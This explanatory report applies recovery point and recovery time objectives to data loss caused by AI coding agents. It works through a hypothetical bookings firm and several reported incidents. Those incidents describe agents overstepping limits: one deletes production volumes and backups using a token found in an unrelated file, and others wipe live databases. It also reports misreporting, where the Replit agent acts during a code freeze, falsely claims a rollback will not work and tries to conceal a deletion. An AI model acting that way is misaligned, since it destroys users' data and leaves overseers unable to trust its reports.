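# Recovery point and recovery time objectives as measures of how far AI agent damage can be reversed

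## What recovery point and recovery time objectives are

Recovery point objective (RPO) and recovery time objective (RTO) are two targets from disaster recovery, the part of IT planning for restoring computer systems after a fire, a hardware failure, an attack or a mistake. The RPO limits how much recent data an organisation may lose, and the RTO limits how long a system may take to come back. Planners choose both in advance for each system.

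The same two targets can describe damage by AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by calling tools, for example by running commands or changing a database. In *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, Jacobs described how, in April 2026, an agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 took nine seconds to wipe the main database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Three months later, in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, Antipov (2026) reported that a newer model, Claude Opus 5, had mistaken a live database for a test one and destroyed it, and that backups saved only part of the data.

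Suppose that an agent deletes a database and the staff restore a backup. Was the damage reversible? An invented firm that takes bookings online makes the question concrete. Its day goes like this:

- **02:00.** The nightly backup runs.
- **16:00.** An AI agent deletes the bookings database, and the service stops.
- **16:30.** Staff notice.
- **22:30.** The service returns, running on the copy from 02:00.

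The database is back, but it is missing every booking, change and cancellation that customers made between 02:00 and 16:00, and nobody could book anything for six and a half hours. Simply saying that the damage was reversed would leave out most of what the firm's owner would want to know. Saying that it wasn't would be worse, since everything up to 02:00 survived.

### The definitions

Many planners take their vocabulary from the *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems* (Swanson, Bowen and colleagues, 2010), a guide by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It defines a backup as a copy of files and programs made to help with recovery if the need arises. In a restore, staff load that copy into the system, and it becomes the working data again.

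They define the RPO as the point in time to which an organisation must recover its data after an outage. Taken literally, that is a clock time, such as 02:00 this morning, but most people quote the RPO as a length of time. AWS's *Business Continuity Plan (BCP)*, a page of guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, defines it as the longest acceptable time since the last point from which data can be recovered. Nikolovski and Mitrevski (2025), in *Modeling and Simulation of Data Protection Systems for Business Continuity*, treat it as the "age" of the data in the backup. These definitions are compatible. With an RPO of four hours, the recovered data should date from no more than four hours before the failure.

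Swanson and colleagues define the RTO as the longest time a system resource can stay unavailable before the effect on other systems, and on the work that depends on them, becomes unacceptable. AWS defines it more simply as the maximum acceptable delay between the interruption of a service and its restoration.

The maximum tolerable downtime (MTD) is the longest outage that an organisation can bear before the harm becomes unacceptable, and it sets an upper limit on the RTO. Both measures limit time offline, but an RTO applies to a piece of technology, such as a database server, while an MTD applies to the work that people do with it, such as taking bookings or sending invoices. In an illustrative example, Swanson and colleagues set an MTD of 72 hours for invoicing and only 30 hours for preparing reports, where the feared consequence is bad press.

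Work does not return to normal at the moment the server does. Staff still have to check that the restored data is right, enter whatever is missing and clear the backlog. Planners call this stretch the work recovery time (WRT), and Nikolovski and Mitrevski tie the three quantities together in one equation:

MTD = RTO + WRT

TechTarget's *Why maximum tolerable downtime is a key business metric* gives a slightly looser version, in which the MTD should equal or exceed the sum, so planners can leave some slack. Under either version, an organisation that can bear 24 hours without a process and needs 8 hours to check and re-enter data has at most 16 hours for the technical restore. Swanson and colleagues don't use the term WRT, but they also conclude that the RTO must normally be shorter than the MTD, because the time spent reprocessing data counts towards the MTD.

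The RPO does not appear in the equation, and Swanson and colleagues explicitly keep it out of the MTD. It still has an indirect effect, because the more data a restore leaves missing, the more there is to re-enter and the longer the WRT. For example, PocketOS founder Jer Crane spent hours with customers piecing bookings together from payment histories, calendar entries and confirmation emails, according to Jacobs. All of that labour counts as work recovery in the equation, and it was needed because data was missing.

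### Targets and results

Planners set recovery objectives before an incident, so it helps to have separate names for the actual results. The data-loss window is the period whose data an organisation actually lost. The downtime is the actual time between the loss of service and its return.

| | Target, set in advance | Result, measured afterwards | Result for the bookings firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | RPO | Data-loss window | 14 hours (02:00 to 16:00) |
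| Time | RTO | Downtime | 6.5 hours (16:00 to 22:30) |

Whether those results count as a success depends on the targets. Atlassian, which sells workplace software, publishes an RPO of 1 hour and an RTO of 6 hours for its cloud products. The bookings firm would have missed that RPO by 13 hours and that RTO by half an hour. It would have met an RPO of 24 hours and an RTO of 8 hours. The customers' missing bookings are the same in either case, so whether an organisation "met its objectives" after an agent's mistake depends as much on its plan as on the damage.

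Before an incident there are no recovery results, so the target has to serve as a forecast. Its accuracy depends on how it was chosen. A manager may have picked it because it sounded acceptable. Ohio State University takes a more useful approach. Its staff set the RTO by how quickly a system can be recovered, rounded up to the next value on a fixed scale. A system that needs 26 hours to recover is recorded as 48 hours, because the scale has no value between 24 and 48. Even so, the university warns that recovery would take longer than the documented times after large events, such as ransomware spreading through the organisation or the loss of the staff who would do the recovery.

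### When the clock starts

The staff of the bookings firm noticed the deletion half an hour after it happened. Published definitions differ on whether that half hour counts against the RTO.

AWS measures the RTO from the interruption of service, so the time taken to detect the incident counts toward it. According to AWS's *Detection*, a team with an RTO of one hour has to detect the incident, notify the right people, escalate, declare a disaster and complete the recovery within that hour. In the terms for its cloud applications, Oracle (2026) measures the RTO from its own decision to activate disaster recovery. The RTO is 12 hours for many of those applications, so if Oracle took three hours to make that decision, a customer could be offline for 15 hours and Oracle would still meet its objective.

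The NIST guide supports both readings. In the main text, Swanson and colleagues count the time a resource is unavailable. In the glossary, they count the time its components spend "in the recovery phase", which begins only after someone has activated the plan, notified the staff and, if possible, assessed the outage. According to Forrester's *Why Recovery Time Objectives (RTOs) Can Be Misleading*, the confusion arises because business managers take the RTO to mean the longest time their service can be unavailable, while IT staff take it to mean the time they need to recover the service. IT staff don't normally include the time it takes to declare a disaster, which may need an executive's decision.

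Whether a recovery meets its RTO can depend on when the clock starts. If the bookings firm had an RTO of 6 hours, its recovery missed the target when counted from the loss of service at 16:00 (6.5 hours), but met it when counted from detection at 16:30 (exactly 6 hours). Counting from the decision to restore would shorten the recovery time further, by however long the staff spent working out what had happened.

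From here on, this report measures downtime from the loss of service to its return. Downtime starts at the loss because customers begin to feel the harm then, and because slow detection is part of the harm an agent's mistake causes. Work recovery happens after the service returns, so it isn't counted. Ohio State University ends its RTO at a similar point, when IT staff hand a working system back to the business for data validation.

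The same problem affects measures of data loss, though to a lesser extent. AWS measures data loss up to the interruption of service, while Oracle measures it from the first lost transaction to the declaration of a disaster. For the bookings firm, AWS's method gives 14 hours. Oracle's could give nearly 14.5, even if someone had declared a disaster as soon as the staff noticed. The 14-hour figure is more useful because it covers the period in which customers' bookings were actually lost.

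### Why one number is not enough

An incident can be bad on one of the two measures and not the other, so a single score cannot cover both.

On 5 April 2022, 775 Atlassian customers lost access to their products. No AI agent was involved, but the figures are unusually clear. Atlassian restored the first of these customers on 8 April and the last by 18 April, and some were offline for up to 14 days. No customer lost more than five minutes of data. Atlassian now publishes an RPO of one hour and an RTO of six hours, though its targets in 2022 may have been different. By the current targets, the worst-affected customers' data loss would have been within the RPO, but their outage would have exceeded the RTO by more than 13 days.

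In the reverse case, a company copies its database once a week to a standby machine that is always ready to take over. An agent deletes the live database just before the next copy is due. The staff switch to the standby and restore service within ten minutes. The recovery would look very successful if judged by downtime alone, but almost a week of data is gone.

PocketOS is closer to that second pattern than to Atlassian's, though its outage still lasted around 30 hours, according to Kamel (2026) in *Claude-Powered AI Coding Tool Wipes Entire Company Database In Nine Seconds*. The company's backups were on the same storage volume as the live data and were lost with it, and in the first days its newest usable copy was three months old, as Jacobs reported. The downtime was less than a tenth as long as the longest outages at Atlassian, but the gap in the data at that stage was about 26,000 times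 as large.

The measures can diverge like this because they depend on different things. The data-loss window is the age of the newest usable copy when the agent acts. At 16:00 the bookings firm had already lost 14 hours of bookings, and restoring the same backup faster would not have recovered any of them. The length of the downtime still depended on how soon somebody noticed the damage and how the restore went.

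Planners therefore choose the two targets separately, and the combinations vary widely. Oracle sets an RPO of 1 hour for most of its applications with an RTO of 12 hours, and the same RPO for a field-service product with an RTO of 5 hours. By contrast, in the data centre that Nikolovski and Mitrevski studied, a backup system combining local and cloud storage had a target RPO of up to seven days and a target RTO of at most five hours. Presumably a week-old copy of that data was still useful if it was restored the same day.

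The agent's deletion at the bookings firm was reversible up to 02:00, and the firm went 6.5 hours without service. Both data loss and downtime are matters of degree, since the firm could have lost an hour of data or a month of it, and could have been offline for minutes or for weeks. When one incident loses more data and another lasts longer, there is no neutral way to say which was more reversible. An archive could probably tolerate two weeks offline if it recovered every record, whereas an ambulance dispatcher would give up a good deal of old data to be running again in ten minutes. Reversibility may also have more than these two dimensions, because a restore recovers only what is in the database. If the agent had also emailed the firm's customers to say that their bookings were cancelled, those emails would still be in their inboxes at 22:30.

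## How much data a restore loses

The bookings firm could shorten its 14-hour data-loss window by copying its data more often, or by copying every change as it happens. How much this helps depends on the cause of the loss. Some of the methods that protect best against a broken disk give almost no protection against damage done by an agent.

### Copies made at intervals

The firm's nightly backup is a periodic backup, in which a program copies the whole database on a schedule. Let T be the number of hours between backups. The worst time for a deletion is just before the next backup, when the newest copy is T hours old. If the deletion comes at a random time, every age between 0 and T is equally likely, and the average is half of T:

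average data-loss window = (1/T) × ∫₀ᵀ x dx = T/2

With nightly backups, the firm should expect to lose 12 hours of data on average and 24 hours at worst. Raff Technologies, a cloud host, tells its customers they could lose up to 24 hours of data with daily backups and up to 7 days with weekly ones. On Railway, the cloud host that PocketOS also used, askara (2025) had chosen weekly backups, and the newest copy was six days old when the database crashed.

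T/2 slightly understates the average window, because a backup can't be restored until it finishes. Suppose each backup takes d hours and holds the data as it stood at the start. If the agent deletes the database while a backup is running, staff have to go back to the previous one. The average window is then T/2 + d and the worst case is T + d. For nightly backups that take an hour, the average is 13 hours and the worst case is 25 hours.

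Missed backups matter more, because each one adds another T to the worst-case loss. Railway's database guide, *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, describes a scheduler that skips a backup if the last one is still running. A database that takes slightly more than an hour to copy would therefore get its "hourly" backup every two hours. The guide also warns that a backup is unverified until someone has restored it. It recommends practising a restore and recording the age of the copy, which is the real recovery point.

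Many agents work when staff are around to give them tasks, so they don't act at random times either. If accidents are spread evenly between 09:00 and 17:00, a backup from 02:00 is 11 hours old on average when one happens. A backup from 18:00 the evening before is 19 hours old, although T is 24 hours in both cases. The firm could lose much less data by taking an extra backup just before it gives an agent a risky job. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) describes a forthcoming service from Prisma, a company that makes database tools, that can automatically take a backup immediately before it changes a database's structure.

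A snapshot is another kind of periodic copy. It preserves a whole storage volume (a virtual disk) as it was at one instant. It takes up little space at first because the storage system needs extra room only for the blocks that change afterwards. This makes frequent snapshots practical, but as with other periodic backups, a restore can lose everything written since the last one. Railway offers automatic snapshots every 24 hours, 7 days or 30 days, so the worst-case loss ranges from a day to a month of data. Snapshots often sit on the same storage as the live data, so one failure can destroy both.

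### Copies that follow every change

Databases keep a log of their changes. For point-in-time recovery, a program continuously copies that log to separate storage and periodically saves a full copy of the database there. To restore, the software loads the last full copy made before the chosen moment and replays the log up to that moment.

Railway's *Point-in-Time Recovery* describes a program for MySQL databases that makes a full copy once a day and closes a section of the log every minute so that it can be uploaded. Staff can therefore restore a database to its state about a minute ago, but no later. Railway also sets a 60-second limit on how long Postgres waits before archiving a section of the log.

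With this arrangement, the bookings firm would have lost a minute of data or less. If the agent had used a database command to delete the tables and left the server running, the last minute of the log would still have reached the archive, and staff could have restored the database to the second before the deletion. If the agent had deleted the server's disk, the last minute of the log might have been lost too.

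The protection starts with the first full copy made after someone turns it on, so nobody can turn it on after an accident and restore to the day before. It also depends on uploads to archive storage. According to Railway, if that storage stays unreachable and 5 GiB of Postgres log builds up, the program discards log data to keep the database running. That shortens the period that staff can restore.

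A replica is a second running database that repeats every change made to the main one. With a synchronous replica, the main database confirms a booking to the customer only after the replica has it too, so the firm loses no confirmed bookings if the main disk fails. An asynchronous replica lags slightly behind, so the firm might lose the last few moments of data.

A synchronous replica is about the best protection against disk failure, but it doesn't help when an agent drops the tables. The replica applies the deletion immediately, just as it would a new booking. The firm then has two empty databases and has to restore the backup from 02:00.

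One solution is a delayed replica, which applies each change only after a set time. Both Postgres and MySQL support this. If staff notice the deletion in time, they can pause the replica, let it catch up to the moment just before the deletion, and lose almost nothing. At the bookings firm, staff noticed after 30 minutes. A one-hour delay would have left them another half hour to act, but with a 20-minute delay the replica would have dropped its own tables at 16:20.

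| Copy held by the bookings firm | Data lost if the disk fails at 16:00 | Data lost if the agent drops the tables at 16:00 |
|---|---|---|
| Nightly backup, stored elsewhere | 14 hours | 14 hours |
| Hourly snapshot on the same disk | Everything | Up to 1 hour |
| Point-in-time recovery, log stored elsewhere | About a minute | About a second |
| Replica with a one-hour delay | Almost nothing | Almost nothing, if staff pause it before 17:00 |
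| Synchronous replica | Nothing | Everything |

"Everything" in the table assumes that the firm has no other copy.

### What the agent's credentials can reach

The last column of the table also assumes that the agent damages only the live database. That may be too generous. An agent works with credentials, such as a password or an API token (a string of characters that lets a program give commands to a service), and the same credentials may allow it to delete the copies. The data-loss window then depends on the newest clean copy that survives:

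data-loss window = t_a − t_c

Here t_a is the time of the agent's action and t_c is the time of the newest clean copy that the agent's credentials cannot reach. A planner can't count on the copies within the agent's reach, though the agent may well leave some of them alone.

Suppose the bookings firm backs up its data to its main cloud account every night at 02:00. On Sundays at the same time, it also sends a copy to a different company, under a password the agent has never had. The deletion happens on a Thursday at 16:00. If the agent holds only the database password, it cannot delete the nightly backups, and the firm loses 14 hours of data. If the agent holds a token for the whole cloud account, the firm has to plan on losing everything since Sunday's copy, which is 110 hours of data. Hourly snapshots in the cloud account would cut the 14-hour loss to one hour at most, but would not reduce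 the 110-hour loss.

So a firm has different data-loss windows for a failed disk, an agent with a database password, and an agent with control of the cloud account. If a planner worked out a 24-hour RPO with broken hardware in mind, it is a poor guide to how much data the firm could lose to an agent.

The amount of data lost also depends on the type of command. When an agent asks the cloud host to delete a disk, the command doesn't pass through the database's log, so a live replica on another disk would survive unless the agent's credentials also cover that disk.

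It can be hard to tell which backups an agent can reach. When staff use Railway's point-in-time recovery, the restored database gets the credential for the original's archive. Railway warns that this credential can write as well as read, so anyone who can see the restored database's settings can also change the archive. A firm that restores a copy for its agent to experiment on might therefore give the agent the ability to damage the firm's best backup.

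According to Railway, a separately stored export is the only copy that survives if someone deletes the volume or the whole project. But the guide's example puts the exports in a bucket inside the same project, and the guide mentions storage with another company only as an alternative. An agent with a token for the whole account could presumably delete that bucket too.

### PocketOS

On Friday 24 April 2026, PocketOS lost access to all its recent backups in a single command. Crane published his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the next day. The agent was running in Cursor, a coding tool, and doing a routine task in the company's staging environment (a test version of its system). It hit a credential problem and tried to fix it by deleting a Railway volume. It found the API token it needed for this in a file unrelated to the task.

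Crane's team had created the token to add and remove web domains, and he didn't know that it could also delete live data. Railway agrees that the token could do this. Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the token had access to the entire account, the broadest of the four levels Railway offers, and that the easiest way through Railway's set-up process led to that level.

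Railway mentioned in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes the backups stored on it. At least one user had worried about this before the incident. In *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*, tlonny feared accidentally wiping a live database and losing its backups too. If PocketOS had judged its exposure by the age of its newest backup, it would have greatly underestimated how much data it could lose, because the only copy its staff could restore was three months old.

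The agent deleted the volume through an older API route, where deletion took effect immediately. A person who deleted it through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo the deletion.

PocketOS restored the old copy. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane wrote that his customers were operational again but with large gaps in their data. In his post, he said he had waited 30 hours for Railway to say whether it could recover the data. News reports often describe a 30-hour outage instead, as does the AI-generated text of the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, but the service may have returned sooner, in a reduced form.

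Reports differ on how much data PocketOS permanently lost. Jacobs described the loss of the three months of data as permanent, and Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* also reported that the recent data could not be fully recovered. Both accounts match what Crane knew on Saturday, but on Sunday he announced that Railway had recovered the data. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, quoted him as saying that Railway's chief executive got it restored within 30 minutes of finding out. Abdelwahab wrote that the customer was back "with all their data", and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) described the restoration as "apparently in full".

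The later accounts are more convincing. Railway had an interest in reporting a full recovery, but Crane had spent the weekend criticising Railway in public and had contacted lawyers, so he had little reason to help it exaggerate. The final data-loss window was probably very short, but nobody outside the two companies can measure it because neither Railway nor Crane has published the time of the last recovered booking.

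It isn't entirely clear which copy Railway used, either. Abdelwahab said Railway keeps "disaster backups" for every customer at another site, in case of events such as hardware failure. He also wrote that the deletion had made PocketOS's ordinary backups "look unavailable", which suggests that some may still have existed.

A customer could not have planned on that rescue. In *Volume accidentally overwritten*, posted ten days before the PocketOS deletion, mihaelgirotto01-ai (2026) asked Railway for help with three months of lost data. Railway's support bot replied that the company had no copies beyond the backups that customers set up themselves. The bot gave a similar answer after an outage in May, in the thread *PostgreSQL Service Crashed and Recent Data Is Missing After Restart*. The bot may have been wrong, or Railway may use its disaster backups only in exceptional cases.

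Even when a host steps in, its copy of the data may be old. In 2025, Railway staff apologised to another customer, jsj3473, for putting a volume into an incorrect state, then started a disaster recovery. The customer reported that the recovered volume only had data up to 24 April, but they needed data up to 24 June.

Railway has since extended the 48-hour grace period to deletions through the API, and it now delays deleting the backups too. If an agent repeats the PocketOS mistake, this works much like a delayed replica, and staff who notice within two days lose no data. The grace period doesn't appear to cover every way of destroying a volume. When muckenhammer-create (2026) asked in *Production Data Loss* about a volume replaced that May, the reply distinguished between deleting a volume, which has the grace period, and wiping it, which apparently doesn't.

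Early estimates of the loss can also be wrong because they come from the agent that caused it. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin and told him that a rollback would not work. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin then recovered the data manually. An agent's claim about what can be recovered is a poor basis for abandoning a restore or measuring the damage.

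### A live database used as a test database

In the Claude Opus 5 case of July 2026, a developer had connected the agent directly to the live database of a personal website and let it run commands to fix problems with the database's structure. According to Antipov, the agent ran Prisma's "migrate diff" command, which compares two versions of a database's structure.

Prisma needs an empty scratch database, called a shadow database, to make the comparison. Madden, who leads engineering on the tool, explains that Prisma wipes the shadow database at the start of every run without asking for confirmation. The agent had entered the live database's address in the shadow database field, so Prisma wiped the live database.

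The reset affected all 22 tables, and the losses included users, reviews and almost 130 entries about software tools. Prisma then began to rebuild the structure from outdated files that did not describe the tables for blog posts and API keys, so those two tables disappeared completely.

The agent reset the database with Prisma, which works through the ordinary database connection, so a live replica would presumably have lost its tables as well. The agent never asked for a volume to be deleted or used a token with power over a whole cloud account.

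AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) records that the developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content. Antipov credits the recovery partly to backups and partly to data that survived elsewhere. The story rests on the developer's own Reddit post, and none of these accounts gives the backup's age, so the data-loss window cannot be calculated.

### Rebuilding records from outside sources

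In both cases, people filled gaps in the restored data from other sources, so the data-loss window can overstate the final loss. At PocketOS, these sources included calendar entries, confirmation emails and payment records at Stripe, a payments company, all of which were outside the agent's reach.

This works best for events that left a record with somebody else. At the bookings firm, a customer who paid online at 11:00 would appear in the payment company's records and have a confirmation email. A customer who phoned to cancel a free booking might have left no record. Even the paid booking may be incomplete, since a payment record can show the amount and the payer without showing what time they booked.

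Outside records can also conflict with a restored database. Crane found that Stripe was still billing PocketOS's newest customers, even though their accounts were missing from the three-month-old copy. He expected the mismatch to take weeks to fix. Railway's recovery may have made much of that work unnecessary, but hours had already been spent on it.

### Damage that goes unnoticed

Some damage is harder to notice than a deleted database. Suppose the bookings firm's agent instead tries to correct a time-zone setting at 16:00 on a Monday and moves hundreds of bookings by an hour. The website keeps running and customers keep making bookings. Staff discover the mistake at 10:00 on Thursday, after several people have turned up at the wrong time.

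By then the nightly backup has run three more times, and all three copies contain the wrong times. The last clean copy is from Monday at 02:00. Let t_b be the time of that copy and t_d the time when staff find the damage. If they roll the whole database back, they lose everything written between the two:

data-loss window = t_d − t_b = 80 hours

The agent did its damage 14 hours after the clean copy, and staff took another 66 hours to find it. The bookings that customers made in those 66 hours may be valid, but a full rollback removes them along with the errors.

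The 24-hour worst case for nightly backups therefore does not apply to silent damage. If backups run every T hours and staff take L hours to find the damage, a full rollback loses T/2 + L hours of writes on average and T + L at worst. Better backups reduce only T. With point-in-time recovery, the bookings firm could have returned to Monday at 15:59 but would still have lost 66 hours of later writes. It would have gained more by checking its bookings for errors once a day, which would have cut the 66 hours to 24 at most.

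Staff can sometimes avoid a full rollback by restoring the clean copy next to the live database and copying back only the damaged records. They first have to work out which copy is clean, and the tools can make this risky. Restoring one of Railway's volume backups deletes every newer one, according to its guide. Starting with a very old copy to be safe would therefore destroy newer copies that may also have been clean, so it is better to start with the newest and work backwards. Railway's point-in-time recovery avoids this problem because it creates a separate database each time and leaves the original unchanged.

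All of this assumes the clean copy still exists when somebody finds the damage. Hosts delete old copies to save space. If a host keeps each copy for a time R, the clean copy survives only if t_d − t_b is less than R. For the bookings firm, R has to be more than 80 hours.

Some services keep much less than that. DBOS gives free users point-in-time recovery for the past 24 hours, according to its *Database Application Disaster Recovery Made Easy*. With that limit, by Thursday the bookings firm could restore its database only to versions from Wednesday morning onward, all of which would contain the wrong times. Railway keeps 7 days of history for MySQL and about 4 weeks for Postgres, either of which would be enough here.

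Periodic backups usually thin out with age. Railway keeps daily backups for 6 days, weekly ones for a month and monthly ones for three months. If a firm uses all three schedules, the loss grows in steps as detection gets slower:

| Time taken to find the damage | Newest clean copy | Most that a full rollback can lose |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | Daily backup | 3 days |
| 10 days | Weekly backup | 17 days |
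| 40 days | Monthly backup | 70 days |
| 100 days | None | No clean copy to roll back to |

After 100 days, the firm would still have many backups, but all of them would contain the damage. Staff would have to correct the bookings one at a time, using payment records, emails and anything else they could find.

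## How long a restore takes

Staff need time to restore the surviving copy, however old it is. The bookings firm was offline for 6.5 hours, and copying data took less than half of that time. Staff spent the rest noticing the deletion, stopping the agent, working out what to restore and checking that the restore had worked.

### The stages of downtime

Downtime is easiest to estimate as a sum of stages, each of which has to finish before the next can start. Suppose the firm's nightly backup is 2 terabytes (TB) in size. Its 6.5 hours might break down like this:

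| Stage | Hours | What the length depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the damage | 0.5 | Monitoring, or a customer who complains |
| Stopping the agent | 0.2 | Whether staff know which credentials to cancel |
| Finding a usable copy | 1.0 | Records of what copies exist and where |
| Getting authority to restore | 1.0 | Who has to agree, and whether they answer the phone |
| Copying the data | 2.8 | Size of the copy and speed of the equipment |
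| Replaying the log | 0 | The firm has no log to replay |
| Checking the result | 1.0 | How much staff check, and how |
| **Downtime** | **6.5** | |

Catching up on work comes after that and doesn't count as downtime.

Copying is the one stage that a planner can calculate fairly well in advance:

copying time = size of the copy / throughput

Throughput is the rate at which data moves from the backup to the new disk, and the slowest part of the route determines it. At 200 megabytes per second, copying 2 TB takes about 2.8 hours.

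Copying time depends on the size of the whole backup copy, which may be much larger than the damage. If an agent deletes one small table, staff may still have to copy all 2 TB before they can recover it. Copying also takes longer as the business and its data grow, even if nobody changes the plan. At 3 TB, copying would take 4.2 hours and the whole outage would last 7.9 hours, so a firm with an RTO of 8 hours would start to miss it with only slightly more data.

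The more changes a log holds, the longer it takes to replay. If the bookings firm had point-in-time recovery, it would copy the full backup from 02:00 and then replay 14 hours of changes. If the software replayed them seven times as fast as they originally happened, this would add two hours to the restore. A second full backup at 14:00 would cut the replay to about 17 minutes, because only two hours of changes would remain.

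Doubling the throughput with faster equipment would save the firm only 1.4 hours, and its service would still be down until just after 21:00. The stages that depend mainly on people take 3.7 hours at any disk speed.

### What an agent's speed changes

An agent can do damage in seconds, but copying data, replaying logs and getting authorization take as long as they would after a human mistake, because they depend on how fast a disk can write and how soon a manager responds.

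An agent's speed matters most while it is still running. According to Atlassian (2022), an ordinary script deleted 883 of the company's customer sites between 07:38 and 08:01 one day in April 2022, or about 38 a minute. The timing would be similar for an agent working through a list. When the first customer complained at 07:46, around 575 sites were left, assuming a steady pace, so somebody who stopped the script immediately could have saved most of them. Staff didn't confirm the link between the complaint and the script until 08:53.

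The company's monitoring hadn't raised an alarm because the script deleted the sites through a standard workflow. An agent with a valid password would presumably look as normal. When a single command does all the harm, as at PocketOS, there may be nothing left to stop. Staff should still cancel the agent's credentials before they restore anything, or the agent could delete the new copy too.

An agent's speed can also indirectly lengthen the later stages of a restore. If an agent edits 50,000 records in a few minutes, staff have more to check than if an employee had edited 50. If it works across several systems, they also have more places to look for a clean copy.

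A second agent might speed up the recovery, for example by searching for backups or comparing the restored records with the payment company's. Even if finding the backups and checking the records took no time, the bookings firm would still be offline for 4.5 hours. Its staff would also have to rely on the agent to tell them which backups exist.

### Delays that aren't technical

On the night of 26 February 2026, the coding agent Claude Code deleted the course platform of DataTalks.Club, which held two and a half years of students' homework and projects. Grigorev's *How I Dropped Our Production Database* gives a timeline detailed enough to split into stages.

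He was using Terraform, a program that builds and deletes cloud systems and keeps a "state file" listing everything it manages. That file was still on his old computer, so Terraform began to build duplicates of existing systems. He stopped it, asked the agent to delete the duplicates and copied over an archive containing the old file. He didn't notice that the agent then replaced the current state file with the old one. When the agent ran Terraform's destroy command to finish the clean-up, it worked from a list that included the live platform.

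Grigorev discovered the damage quickly, at around 23:00, because he looked at the site himself. AWS's console showed that a backup had run at 02:00, but he couldn't open it. Around midnight he upgraded his support plan to get a response within an hour, which added about 10% to his cloud bill. By 00:30, AWS support had found a snapshot that he couldn't see. After a call between 01:00 and 02:00, the support engineer passed the case to an internal team. The database came back at about 22:00 the next day.

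Grigorev says the full recovery took about 24 hours, though his timeline shows 23. About 20 of those hours passed between the end of the call and the return of the database. Copying the data probably took little of that time, because the test restore he now runs every night takes 20 to 30 minutes. He doesn't explain what AWS did during the wait, and recovering a deleted snapshot may have been slow. He had no way to speed it up, and under his new support plan AWS promised only a quick reply.

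Fortune (2026) also reported that AWS support had helped Grigorev restore the data. The age of the restored data is less clear. Grigorev writes that AWS "restored everything", but if AWS used the 02:00 snapshot, it would have been 21 hours old at the time of the deletion.

In the Replit case, the obstacle to a restore was the agent's false claim that a rollback would not work. Fortune reported that the agent had deleted the database during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change the live system. The app was for SaaStr, the business-software community that Lemkin founded. SaaStr says that the database held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles, and that the agent also tried to conceal the deletion.

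Replit's rollback did cover databases. The technology news site The Stack found that, according to the company's quick-start documentation, a rollback returned an app to an earlier checkpoint and reversed any database changes made since. Lemkin used the rollback to recover his data, according to the software engineer Vanlightly.

The AI Incident Database records that the agent's false claim delayed the recovery, but none of these accounts gives the length of the delay. The entry also lists a significant loss of data, which is hard to reconcile with a successful rollback unless it refers to the original deletion. The time was spent searching for a usable copy, and a one-page list of the available copies, written before the incident, would have made the agent's claim easy to check. Trying a rollback on Replit to see if it works discards every change since the checkpoint, including code edits,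 so it makes sense to save those changes first.

### Newer data or an earlier return

When a firm has several copies, the quickest one to restore is often not the newest. The bookings firm had only its nightly backup, so it came back online at 22:30 and lost 14 hours of data. With point-in-time recovery, and every other stage unchanged, it would have come back at 00:30 and lost about a second of data. Two more hours offline late in the evening seems worth accepting to save a day's bookings.

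Grigorev now keeps a spare database so that he can recover quickly. At around 03:00 each night, a program restores the backup from an hour earlier into a new database, runs a simple query on it and switches it off. If the live database disappears, he can start the spare without waiting for any data to copy, but its data may be slightly more than a day old.

The choice is harder when nobody knows whether a newer copy exists. While he waited for AWS, Grigorev had to consider that the data might be gone for good. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy before its host recovered the newer data. A company can restore an old copy first and still use a newer one later, but customers start changing the old copy as soon as it goes live.

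Suppose the bookings firm restores Sunday's copy on Thursday evening, and on Friday evening its cloud host finds the copy made at 02:00 on Thursday. Staff must then merge the writes made since the restore into the newer copy. Some of those writes will be bookings for slots that other customers had already taken, because Sunday's copy showed those slots as free. The firm could avoid these double bookings by reopening the website only for looking up existing bookings until the search for a better copy is over.

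Rushing a restore can also lose data by accident. In the first days of its recovery, Atlassian retrieved some backups by hand and without a consistent policy. As a result, it restored some databases for 57 customers to an earlier point than it had intended. Atlassian found the mistake in an audit and later recovered the missing data.

### Resuming before the data is checked

Checking also delays the return of service, and finance has an explicit international standard for how long that return may take. The Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures (CPMI) and the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) jointly set it for financial market infrastructures, such as payment systems and the clearing houses that stand between buyers and sellers.

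CPMI-IOSCO's *Guidance on cyber resilience for financial market infrastructures* (2016) says these organisations should design and test their systems so that they can safely resume critical operations within two hours of a disruption. They should also be able to complete settlement, the final exchange of money and securities, by the end of the same day. Both targets apply even in "extreme but plausible" scenarios.

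The guidance tells operators to use judgment in deciding what to resume within two hours, so that resuming doesn't increase the risk to themselves or to the organisations connected to them. They should also plan for missing that target, for instance by preparing to handle the most critical transactions first or to process some manually.

Ten years later, CPMI-IOSCO's *Cyber resilience toolkit* (2026) explains in more detail why a fast return may be unsafe. An operator that resumes within two hours of an attack may still have the vulnerability that let the attacker in. If the incident corrupted or destroyed data, staff first have to reconcile their records with those of other parties, which can take a long time.

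The toolkit describes two ways to recover corrupted data. To "fix backward", staff restore everything from the last state they know to be clean, called the golden point. To "fix forward", they keep working from a state they don't fully trust and correct errors in the live data. According to the toolkit, fixing forward is viable only when the corruption is limited or when fixing backward is impractical, for example because it would take too long.

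After the bookings firm's time-zone accident, fixing backward would take the service offline and remove 80 hours of writes. Fixing forward would need no downtime and keep every later booking, but some customers would keep seeing the wrong time until staff corrected their bookings. With a few hundred errors of a known kind, fixing forward looks better. If the agent had changed prices, names and dates in no clear pattern, staff could never be sure they had found every error.

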